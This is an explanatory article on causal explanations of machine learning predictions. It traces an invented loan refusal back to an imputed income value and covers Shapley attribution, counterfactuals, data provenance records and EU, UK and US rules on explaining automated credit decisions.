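# Explaining a machine learning prediction by its causes, from the data's origin to the output

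## What it means to explain a prediction by its causes

A machine learning model is a program that a training procedure fits to past cases so that it can compute predictions for new ones. Its rules come from data and nobody wrote them by hand, so it is often hard to say why it made a particular prediction. The field of explainable AI, or XAI, works on that problem, and many of its methods score how much each input contributed to the prediction. A causal explanation goes further back, covering anything that would have changed the prediction if it had been different, including what happened to the data before the model received it.

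An invented loan refusal shows the difference, and the same case serves as the example throughout. Someone applies for a loan. The applicant pays 1.2 thousand a month on existing debts and has spent 1 year in the present job. The income field on the application is blank. The lender's software fills blanks with the median income in its training data, 3.0 thousand a month (this filling of gaps with estimates is known as imputation). It then works out the payment ratio, which is debt payments as a percentage of income:

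R = 100 × 1.2 / 3.0 = 40

The model computes a risk score of 5 + 0.5R, which comes to 25. The lender refuses every application that scores above 22, so it refuses this one.

To explain the score of 25, we need another score to compare it with. Our reference applicant has been in the same job for 6 years, pays 0.9 thousand on debts and earns 3.0 thousand. The payment ratio is therefore 30, and the score is 20. The model takes both the ratio and the years in the job as inputs, but its formula gives the years no weight. A ranking of features therefore puts the payment ratio first, with all 5 points of the difference, and gives the years in the job zero.

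The ranking is correct, but it doesn't show what went wrong. The applicant's true income is 4.0 thousand. If the field had contained that figure, the ratio would have been 30, the score would have been 20, and the lender would have accepted the application. The lender refused it because the income field was blank and a rule filled it with the wrong value. Neither cause can appear in the ranking because neither is a feature.

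*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) describes this limit in general terms. A learning algorithm uses features and training labels. An explanation algorithm has only those and the learned relationship between input and output. If the true reason for a decision isn't in that information, the explanation algorithm can't recover it. The loan model, for example, processes the 3.0 like any other income.

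### The basic terms

A feature is a variable the model takes as input. The loan model has two, the payment ratio and the years in the job. Income is raw data that the software uses to compute a feature. This step is called feature construction or feature engineering. *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2024) counts it as one part of preprocessing, the work done on data before learning starts.

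A pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw data into features, a trained model and an output. *Machine Learning Pipeline for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, lists the usual stages as collecting data, preparing it and building features, training, validation, then deployment and monitoring. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2024) gives a more useful account for explaining a single prediction. It describes the prediction model as a chain of functions, f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). In the paper's example, f₁ fills missing values with the training mean, f₂ takes logarithms and f₃ is a decision tree. In the loan case, f₁ fills in the income, f₂ divides payments by income and f₃ computes the score.

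They also separate steps that use a number estimated from the training data from steps that don't. The division uses no such number, but the fill-in step uses the 3.0, which the lender's software estimated once from past applicants and reuses for every new blank. On this account, the fill-in rule is as much a part of the prediction model as the 0.5 in the score formula, and an explanation that starts at the ratio covers only the last of three functions. Sauer and colleagues add, citing earlier work, that studies introducing new prediction models often don't report the preprocessing, so an outsider may be unable to find the earlier functions.

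Data provenance is the record of where data came from and which operations changed it. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web's main standards body, W3C, also includes the people involved in its definition. For the income of 3.0, the record could be the single line "field blank, value taken from the training median."

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. In the loan case, arrows run from payments and income to the ratio, from the ratio to the score, and from the score to the decision. No arrow runs from the years in the job to the score. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in calling the set of equations behind such a graph a structural causal model. Each variable has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and from factors outside the model, such as "R = 100 × payments / income" or "score = 5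 + 0.5R". The equations work in only one direction, so raising the ratio raises the score, but overwriting the score by hand would not change the ratio.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts its usual dependence on its own causes. This differs from observing that the variable has that value. Suppose that settled people tend to have both long job tenure and small debts. A clerk who looks up past applicants with 6 years in the job will find lower scores on average. Yet do(years = 6) leaves this applicant's score at 25, because the formula gives years in the job no weight. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the general case, in which several inputs share a hidden common cause. Observing one input's value then changes what one should expect of the others, but setting that value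 does not.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in this particular case if something had been different. Pearl computes it in three steps. The first, abduction, infers the details of the case from the facts: payments of 1.2, a blank income field and 1 year in the job. The second, action, changes only the thing in question, here by setting the income used in the formula to 4.0. The third, prediction, recalculates the output from the equations, giving a ratio of 30, a score of 20 and an acceptance. The filled-in income is therefore a but-for cause of the refusal, meaning that without it the output would have been different. The debt payments are another, because payments of 0.9 with the same filled-in income also give a score of 20. Refusals often have several but-for causes, and the calculation alone does not determine which one is worth reporting.

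The last definition is the one behind most feature rankings in this field. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is an input's contribution averaged over all orders in which the inputs could be added. Let U be the set of n inputs. For any group T of them, let g(T) be the change in the score, starting from the reference applicant, when the inputs in T take the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference values. The Shapley value of input i, as Janzing and colleagues write it, is

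$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\bigl[g(T \cup \{i\}) - g(T)\bigr]$$

With two inputs, both weights are 1/2. Switching neither input adds 0 points, switching only the ratio adds 5, switching only the years adds 0, and switching both adds 5. So the ratio gets ½(5 − 0) + ½(5 − 0) = 5 and the years get ½(0 − 0) + ½(5 − 5) = 0. These values always sum to the whole difference, here 25 − 20. If the reference is a population instead of one person, the analyst has to decide how to draw the inputs not yet switched. Janzing and his co-authors favour interventional attribution, in which these inputs keep their usual joint distribution.

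*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) points out that a high attribution, such as a large Shapley value, does not make changing that feature either necessary or sufficient for a different outcome. Suppose the applicant lowers the ratio, the top-ranked feature, from 40 to 36. The score is still 23, above the cutoff of 22, so the outcome does not change. The ratio's attribution of 5 is its share of a score difference, and the calculation does not use the cutoff.

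### The program, the training process and the world

*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) bases its case for causal explanation on the philosopher James Woodward's view that explanations answer questions about what would have been different. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height, even though either can be calculated from the other. Correlation is symmetric, so it does not capture this difference. For Woodward, X helps explain Y if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson's 2021 Oxford thesis, likewise requires any explanation of an algorithm to be "causal", "pragmatic" and "severely tested".

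Researchers agree less on whether ordinary feature scores meet that demand. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) argues that anyone who holds an input responsible for an output is making a causal claim, which purely correlational methods cannot support. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these are causal only under assumptions about the data-generating process that people rarely state and that rarely hold. The scores of Janzing and colleagues, however, require only the causal knowledge that a program's inputs cause its output, which is hardly in doubt.

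Specifying which system a causal claim is about resolves much of the conflict. The claim could be about at least three systems, and checking whether something is a cause means something different for each.

In the program, inputs cause the output. Janzing and his co-authors distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. The two are normally the same, but in the loan case the applicant earns 4.0 and the program received 3.0. Claims about the program are easy to test, since anyone with access can change an input and run it again. Testing do(R = 30) takes one run, which returns a score of 20. The test neither requires nor provides any knowledge of household finance.

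In training, data cause the model. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) treats training as a causal system because the training settings come before the model's parameters, and the parameters come before both the prediction and any explanation of it. For the data, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) poses the question of how a prediction would change if a particular training example were altered or removed. Retraining without the example would answer this directly, but for large models that usually takes too much computation.

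The question of how training data affects a prediction is ambiguous even with unlimited computing power, because large-scale training is partly random and two runs on the same data can give different models. *MAGIC* (2025) therefore considers how a specific model would have behaved if trained on different data, rather than how a newly initialised model would behave. The term "counterfactual" also needs defining. *GUDA* (2026), which studies groups of training examples for image generators, uses it for a comparison between models trained with and without a group, and states that this is not the individual-level counterfactual of a structural causal model.

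The training data affected the loan refusal in two ways. They set the 5 and the 0.5 in the score formula, and they supplied the median income. If the median had been above roughly 3.53 thousand, the applicant's ratio would have been below 34, and the same formula would have given a score below 22. Someone who studied only how past applicants shaped the formula would miss the effect of the median.

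In the world, features cause one another and cause the outcome the lender cares about, which is whether the borrower repays. For example, more years in a job may raise a person's income, but the program does not represent this link. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) makes this point with a loan model. The relations between the inputs and the loan prediction are correct by definition, since the model produces the prediction, but they do not capture how the inputs affect each other or how they affect default. Even an accurate model can have this limitation. In another of the paper's examples, a model predicts strokes from age, profession, exercise and body mass index, and its output of 15% is the true probability given those features. Changing one of the four still may not change the person's risk in the way it changes the model's output.

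*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) similarly says that the effect of switching one feature while holding the others fixed does not, in general, show causality in real life. The paper looks for the conditions under which it would.

"The payment ratio caused the refusal" is therefore true of the program, but it doesn't explain how training produced the 3.0. A listener could also take it to mean that a high ratio makes people default, since the wording doesn't rule that out. Nobody in the loan case has tested that claim about the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* rightly calls this mix-up a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses.

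Karimi goes much further, arguing that explanations have a ground truth, which is the causal model of whichever system the question concerns. Researchers in explainable AI have long blamed their disagreements on the lack of such a ground truth. In Karimi's account, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the causal model of the world, a question about feature weights is about the causal model of the machine learning model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a particular decision. Karimi also presents two theorems, that the true causal model would be enough to answer six core questions about data, model and decisions completely, and that any other causal model gets at least one of them wrong.

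The theorems matter less than the position. Karimi defines a complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, and the second theorem assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions, which leaves little to prove. Karimi expects the objection that this is a tautology and defends the result as an ideal to aim at, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which people rarely have but keep approximating.

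Karimi concedes that inferring a causal model from data may be as hard as the original problem of explanation, because hidden common causes can mislead the search and several graphs often fit the same observations equally well. Correlational scores may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns, biases or anomalies. Karimi also reports a doubt about the framework itself, that equations over variables poorly capture how people reason about objects, forces and what a reasonable person would have done.

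These difficulties vary greatly for the lender. The lender can read the program's causal model from its code and can rerun the training process at some expense, but has to infer the causal model of the world from incomplete evidence. Much of the explanation, including the discovery of the missing income, can be done before that model is settled.

### From a list of features to a chain of events

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a discipline for work such as tracing "payment ratio" back to the blank field. It calls this discipline explanation engineering, by analogy with requirements engineering in software. In its six stages, designers analyse who needs explanations and why, negotiate between conflicting goals, extract knowledge from the system, formulate the explanation, design the interface and evaluate the result.

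The knowledge extraction stage matters most here. The survey divides a machine learning system into four components, any of which may explain a prediction, and suggests questions for each. The answers in the right-hand column come from the loan case.

| Component | Questions | Loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where did the data come from? What do the attributes mean? | Payments come from the application; the income of 3.0 is the training median |
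| Features | How does feature engineering work here? What do the features add to the raw data? | R = 100 × payments / income |
| Model | Which inputs does it have? Which matter most for this prediction? What kind of model is it? | Payment ratio and years in the job; only the ratio matters; a linear formula |
| Data pipes | How does the system combine or transform outputs before the final prediction? | A score above 22 becomes a refusal |

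A feature ranking is an answer to one question in the third row. The applicant's problem is in the first row, and a question about the whole dataset can still miss it. It is fair to say that the data came from application forms, but this applicant's income value did not, so the question has to be about where that single value came from.

Gomes and colleagues complain that engineers often stop once they have extracted the knowledge. In their view, somebody still has to relate the pieces of a heatmap or a list of top features to one another in most applications. Knowing the top three features is not enough without knowing how the engineers made them from the original data, and it may also help to know where that data came from. They suggest combining all of this, possibly as a "causal chain of events from the data to the model output". In the loan case, the chain starts with a blank income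 field. The software filled it with 3.0, which made the ratio 40 and the score 25. The score was above the cutoff of 22, so the loan was refused.

The idea is good but at an early stage. The paper is a preprint survey that describes the chain in one paragraph, without building a system to produce one. Its complaint about engineers is based on a reading of past literature, and it doesn't count how many projects stop at each point. It also doesn't explain how to decide which events belong in the chain. For example, the years in the job also passed from the form to the model, so a bare log of events would include them even though they made no difference.

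Other work already provides some of the missing parts. Database researchers have long explained results by their lineage (Glavic, Meliou and Roy, *Trends in Explanations*, 2021). In one example from that work, a travel agent unexpectedly finds Xi'an on her list of cities to watch, and the explanation should lead her to the news items or keywords that put it there. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) starts from the explanations an organisation will have to give and has a data engineer model the provenance of each decision, so that queries can later retrieve the content for those explanations.

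*Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (2010) is about what turns such a record into a causal account. A provenance graph records how one output came about. A causal model looks almost the same when drawn, but each node also has a function that gives its value for any values of its parents, including values that never occurred. For example, "Income: 3.0, from the training median" is a record. With R = 100 × payments / income, the score formula and the cutoff, we can use it to work out what effect an income of 4.0 would have had, and to find that 6 years in the job would have made no difference.

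## Deciding whose question the explanation answers

The loan refusal has several but-for causes, and the request "explain this refusal" doesn't specify which to report. The explainer first has to decide what to compare the refusal with, who will read the answer and what that reader wants to do with it.

### Choosing the contrast

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened rather than Q, but often leaves Q unsaid. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil.

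In the loan case, the answer depends on the foil. Suppose the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me and accept the reference applicant?" The reference applicant earns 3.0 thousand a month, and the program used the same figure for this applicant, so income doesn't explain the different decisions. The answer is that this applicant pays 0.3 thousand a month more on debts.

Now suppose the applicant asks, "Why did you refuse me, when someone with my income and my debts qualifies?" The foil is the same applicant with the true income of 4.0 on file. Debt payments are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the blank field. Both questions compare a score of 25 with a score of 20, and both answers are true of the program. But a lender that gave only the first answer would omit its own error without saying anything false.

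The fact can also be that something is missing. Glavic and colleagues retell an example in which an Airbnb analyst investigates a complaint that no shared rooms were available in one Seattle neighbourhood on a particular night. The listings include two shared rooms there, but neither has an availability entry for that date. The analyst could not have learned this from the query's output, because the cause is two missing rows. The blank income field is the same kind of cause.

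Miller's second finding is that explanations are selective. People pick out one or two of an event's many causes, often the ones that strike them as abnormal. By that standard, the blank field is a better candidate than the 0.5 in the score formula, which applies to everyone. But what counts as abnormal depends on the person. If a third of applications leave income blank, the lender's staff will consider the fill-in rule routine, while the applicant will find it very strange.

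He also found that explanations are social. They pass knowledge from one person to another, usually in conversation, and a good explainer leaves out what the listener already knows. Our applicant knows the true income but has never heard of the fill-in rule, and so needs a different explanation from an engineer who knows the rule but not the income.

Miller was describing how people explain things, and the causes they select don't always serve the listener. "Your debts are high for your income" is short, contrastive and easy to follow, but it would also suit a lender that didn't want to discuss how it handles blank fields. An explainer who follows Miller still has to ask whose foil the explanation uses.

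### Collecting the questions

For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Vera Liao, Daniel Gruen and Sarah Miller interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products and built a question bank, a list of questions that users ask about such systems. Its main headings cover the input data, the output, the system's performance, how the system works overall, why it gave this prediction, why it didn't give another one, what would happen if something changed, how to get a different prediction, and what could change without affecting the prediction.

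Most of these fit the loan case easily. Answering "Why not accepted?" requires a foil. "What if my income were 4.0?" can be answered by running the program once. "How could I be accepted?" is a question about recourse, the actions a person could take to get a different decision. Answering it well requires more than the program. "What could change without affecting the refusal?" also has a useful answer, the years in the job.

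The questions on input data fit less well because they are mostly about training data, such as its source, size, biases and how people labelled it. The bank is a good starting list, but pipelines like this one need an extra question about where each value in the case came from.

### Who asks what in the loan case

Gomes and colleagues divide the audience for explanations into engineers, subject specialists, the consumers whom the system affects, and a group of ethicists, lawmakers and insurers. Glavic and colleagues similarly list developers, data analysts and the general public. Both teams give technical detail to the people who build the system and something simpler to everyone else. Gomes and colleagues add that an explanation for consumers should win their trust. In their example of a cancer detector, the patient sees X-rays labelled by doctors beside X-rays labelled by the model, and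 learns that the labels usually match.

That advice would be wrong for our applicant. Evidence that the loan model usually agrees with experienced loan officers might well persuade the applicant to trust it, which would be a mistake here. The applicant needs one specific detail, that the program used an income of 3.0, and is the only person in the example who can see at once that this figure is wrong. The level of detail should depend on what the reader can check or do, and a job title is only a rough guide to that.

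The table writes out a question for each of four people. The loan officer here is an employee who can reopen a refused application.

| Who asks | Question | Use of the answer | Parts of the pipeline it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did you refuse me, when someone with my income and debts qualifies? | Correcting an error or contesting the refusal | The recorded income and its source, then every step to the decision |
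| Loan officer | Why did this file score 25 when a similar one scored 20, and can I rely on the numbers? | Deciding whether to overrule the refusal | Payments, income, the ratio, and a mark on any estimated value |
| Engineer | Why did the software turn a blank into 3.0 instead of asking for the income? | Changing the pipeline | The fill-in rule, the training median, the code and past runs |
| Regulator | Does the lender refuse people with blank incomes whom it would accept on their true incomes? | Enforcing the law | Records of many applications, true incomes, and the names of those responsible |

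A feature ranking is most useful to the loan officer, who can use it to see which number to check. If the file also marks the income as an estimate, the officer can ask for a payslip and rerun the program with the true figure. Without that mark, the officer might well instead check the debt payments, which were correct.

The engineer's question also covers other applicants. An application passes if the ratio is 34 or less, so with the filled-in income of 3.0, payments can be at most 1.02 thousand. The lender therefore refuses everyone who leaves the field blank and pays more than that on debts, whatever they earn. The rule also causes wrong acceptances. Someone who pays 0.9 thousand and really earns 2.0 has a true ratio of 45, which would give a score of 27.5 and a refusal. If that person leaves the income blank, the program computes a ratio of 30 and accepts. Such applicants are unlikely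 to ask for an explanation, so a lender that investigates only complaints will probably miss these cases.

The program alone is enough to work out the 1.02. But the regulator wants to know how many real people the rule has treated wrongly, which also requires their true incomes. The lender may have to collect those.

### The British guidance

*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) gives organisations advice based on a wider set of questions and describes six types of explanation. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote it with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute.

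A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in accessible language. In the loan case, it would trace the decision from the ratio of 40 to the score of 25 and the cutoff of 22. A responsibility explanation names the people who developed and manage the system and the contact for a human review. A data explanation covers which data the organisation used in this decision and how, and the data used to train and test the model. A fairness explanation covers the steps taken against bias and whether the person was treated equitably. A safety and performance explanation covers the system's accuracy, reliability and security, and an impact explanation covers its effects on the person and on society.

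The guidance also separates explanations of process, which show that the organisation followed good practice in building and running the system, from explanations of outcome, which give the reasons for a particular result. The difference matters most for the data explanation. A process explanation might be "We fill missing incomes with the training median, and we tested this rule." An outcome explanation would be "Your income was missing, and we used 3.0." The applicant could read the process explanation on a website without realising that it applied to them.

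Of the frameworks discussed so far, this one most clearly covers the applicant's problem, because it treats data as a separate type of explanation. It is advice, not a statutory code. Parliament has since rewritten the UK's rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so the document's legal passages need checking against the current law.

### European law: the right of access

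The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this gave people a right to an explanation of the decision made about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

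A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached her score, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, even though its assessment had led to the refusal.

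A court in Vienna appointed an expert to help decide what information the firm still had to give her. The expert wanted the firm to disclose at least her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

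The Court of Justice set a different standard. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the customer's personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data were used in the decision, because the main purpose of the right is to let people give their side and contest the result.

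For credit profiles, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court didn't require this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, and it didn't ask for a ranking of features.

The word "actually" means that if the real profile differed from the one described to the customer, the firm has to explain the procedure behind the real one. An explanation taken from a simplified copy of a model would therefore be risky wherever the copy and the model disagree.

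In the loan case, the lender could write, "We would have accepted you with a payment ratio of 34 or less." This counterfactual is correct, but it would baffle the applicant, whose true ratio is 30. It would be better to write, "We used an income of 3.0 thousand. With a recorded income of about 3.53 thousand or more, we would have accepted you." This version is also closer to the judgment, since it tells the applicant which data the program used.

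The judgment is less direct about where data came from. The Vienna court had asked whether the firm must disclose the origin of its input variables, and the Court of Justice answered with its general standard instead of approving a list. Other parts of Article 15 cover much of this. Its opening words give people access to the data themselves, and the Court pointed out that this is the part that lets them check the data for accuracy. Article 15(1)(g) also entitles them to any available information about the source of data the company didn't collect from them.

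The Court also noted that data a company generates about someone can count as personal data under the GDPR's information duties. An income that software assigns to a named applicant seems to qualify, although nobody asked the Court about imputation. A lender that receives a full access request should therefore expect to disclose both the income of 3.0 and its source, the training median.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from disclosing more. An Austrian law supported this argument by generally ruling out access that would endanger a business secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret, or another person's protected data, must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The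 lender might have an argument for keeping the 0.5 in its formula secret, but it would struggle to justify withholding the income it recorded for the applicant.

An earlier ruling makes it harder for a lender to escape these duties by having a person pass the score along. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts, the Court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The score in that case was bought from an outside agency. The same reasoning may apply to a lender's own officer who approves whatever the model recommends, but the ruling doesn't extend to that situation.

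### European law: the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the wording as of 27 July 2026 on its page *Article 86*. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

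Austria's Sozialministerium, in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and news reports such as the one by Euronews (2025) described a delay to December 2027 for high-risk uses, including the assessment of loan applications. That delay does not necessarily apply to Article 86.

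The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. The amending regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for these systems, to 2 December 2027, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compliance alert, likewise treats 2 August 2026 as the date for everything the Omnibus didn't postpone. Article 86 has therefore applied since that date.

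It is unclear how much Article 86 covers at present, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. The Omnibus also restates a transitional rule for systems in use before the new date. Read literally, the rule applies the whole regulation to operators of those systems only if the design changes significantly from that date on. The Act counts organisations that use a system as operators, so on this reading a lender that put its loan model into service in 2025 and never redesigned it would owe nobody an explanation under Article 86. A court could read the rule more narrowly, because the preamble to the Omnibus presents it mainly as relief from new design and certification requirements. Until a court settles the point, a lender would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

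Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If the lender's software refuses the applicant without human involvement, the GDPR right takes precedence, so Article 86 matters mainly where an officer makes a real decision using the model's score. For this reason, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, predicts that Article 86 may have limited practical effect.

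The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Court's interpretation of "meaningful information" should also apply to Article 86, and that an explanation should include the specific data used, the other inputs and how they led to the outcome. It also wants organisations to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons whenever they decline to explain. These are proposals for official guidelines. Article 86 itself requires the "main elements" of the decision, which will usually include the main reasons, but it doesn't mention data sources or counterfactuals.

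### United States law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses a credit application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must match the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

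This is the legal demand that feature attribution fits best. The official interpretation addresses the choice of reference by describing two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, and the lender may use either, or another method that produces similar results.

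For our applicant, the reason would be the payment ratio, which the regulation's sample form words as "excessive obligations in relation to income". That phrase accurately describes the number the program scored, but it would be false for an applicant whose true ratio is 30. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to say where the income figure came from or what figure would have led to an acceptance. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does require a lender to name the credit bureau if it relied on a credit report, but that requirement doesn't cover a median taken from training data.

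Under Regulation B, a lender that receives an incomplete application can send a notice, before making a decision, that lists the missing information and sets a deadline for supplying it. Asking for the income this way would have been better than filling it in, because there would have been no refusal that needed explaining.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too opaque for them to identify any. In 2023 it warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on the sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025, so it's worth checking the status of both circulars before citing either. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from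 the regulation and its official interpretation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

### Writing the question down

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers should define the problem before they design a method to solve it. Someone explaining a single refusal can do the same by first writing down a specification like this one, filled in for the applicant.

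| Item | Entry for the applicant |
|---|---|
| Reader and use | The applicant, who wants to correct an error or contest the refusal |
| Fact and foil | Refused, rather than accepted as someone with this income and these debts would be |
| System | The program, from the application form to the decision |
| What may change | The recorded income; the payments, the formula and the cutoff stay fixed |
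| Starting point | The income field as the lender received it |
| Legal duty | In the EU, the data used, their source and the procedure applied; in the US, the specific principal reasons |
| Check | Rerun with an income of 4.0 and expect a score of 20 and an acceptance |

The engineer's explanation would treat the fill-in rule as the part that may change, and the check would cover many applications. The regulator's answer depends on what people really earn, so the system being explained would include the world the data describes.

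The explanation's starting point narrows the choice of method most. For the applicant, it rules out any method that begins at the payment ratio. Even a method that begins at the income field will fail if the lender stored the 3.0 without noting that it was an estimate.

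## Recording where the data came from and how it was changed

The loan model receives a payment ratio computed from 3.0 whether the applicant typed 3.0 into the income field or left it blank and the fill-in step supplied that number. Nobody can tell from the ratio or the trained model which of the two happened, so the lender has to record it while the fill-in step is running.

Deleted rows are even harder to recover. *Capturing and Querying Fine-grained Provenance of Preprocessing Pipelines in Data Science* (Chapman, Missier and colleagues, 2021) records how a pipeline prepared the COMPAS data for a model that predicts whether people will reoffend. The pipeline deleted records with missing values, leaving 6,907 of the original 7,214. A model trained on the 6,907 doesn't show whose records the other 307 were, or whether they differed from the rest.

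A lender that kept its raw data and code could rerun the pipeline after a complaint and record the steps then, but the rerun will match the original only if the data, code and settings are still the same. If the lender has since updated the median to 3.2, the rerun will produce a ratio of 37.5, which had nothing to do with the refusal.

The record also has to show which table a fill-in value came from. Chapman and colleagues discuss a Data Science Stack Exchange user whose model predicted the same value for every row. The user had filled the gaps in the training and test sets with each set's own average, instead of using the training average for both. A record of how each step changed the spread of values would have shown the two sets becoming more different.

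### The income cell in the W3C model

PROV, the W3C standard for provenance, describes a history using three kinds of things. An entity is an item such as a file, a table or a single value. An activity, such as a run of the fill-in step, happens over a period and uses or creates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that has some responsibility for an activity.

Chapman and colleagues apply this model to single cells. They identify each entity by its row, its column and the number of the step that produced it, so the blank income cell and the later cell containing 3.0 are two separate entities. Overwriting the blank in the table does not remove it from the record. For the loan case, the record would contain these statements:

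- The median calculation used the incomes of past applicants and generated the training median, 3.0.
- The fill-in step used the blank cell and the training median.
- The fill-in step generated a new version of the cell, containing 3.0, and invalidated the blank one.
- The new version derives from the training median. It also derives from the blank cell, because PROV counts an update as a derivation.
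- The division used the 3.0 and the payments of 1.2. It generated the ratio of 40, which derives from both.
- The lender's software carried out these activities on behalf of the engineer who wrote the fill-in rule.

A program traces a value to its origin by looking up the activity that generated the value, then the entities that activity used, then the activities that generated those entities, and so on until nothing is left to look up. From the ratio of 40, this search reaches the income of 3.0, then the blank field and the median, and finally the incomes of past applicants.

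In PROV, if one entity derives from another, some activity must have used the second, but an activity can use an entity without its result deriving from it. For example, the scoring step used both the ratio and the years in the job, but someone who knows the formula would record that the score derives only from the ratio.

Chapman and colleagues' records contain entities and activities but no agents. A lender that copied their design would need to add agents, because the regulator in the loan case wants to know who was responsible for the rule.

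### A formula for joined tables

The search just described lists the sources but doesn't show whether the result needed all of them. Database researchers record which sources were needed with provenance polynomials, formulas with one variable for each source row.

Suppose the lender keeps applications in one table and debts in another. It joins the two on the customer number to list every applicant who has a debt. Customer 17 has one row in the applications table, a, and two rows in the debts table, b₁ for a car loan and b₂ for a credit card. The formula for customer 17's entry in the list is

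$$a \cdot b_1 + a \cdot b_2 = a \cdot (b_1 + b_2)$$

Multiplication joins rows that must all be present, and addition joins alternatives. To see what would happen without a row, we set its letter to 0 and the others to 1. The entry stays in the list if the total is above 0. Without the car loan, the formula gives 1 · (0 + 1) = 1, so customer 17 stays on the list. Without the application, it gives 0 · (1 + 1) = 0, so customer 17 drops off the list.

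Glavic and colleagues use an abstract version of this join to distinguish why-provenance, which would only list the three rows, from how-provenance, which is the formula. Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, attach such a formula to every row of a prepared training set, as a step towards estimating each source row's importance. In their formulas, multiplication comes from joins and addition comes from unions, which stack one table on top of another. They can then work out which training rows would remain if any group of source rows were deleted, without running the preparation again.

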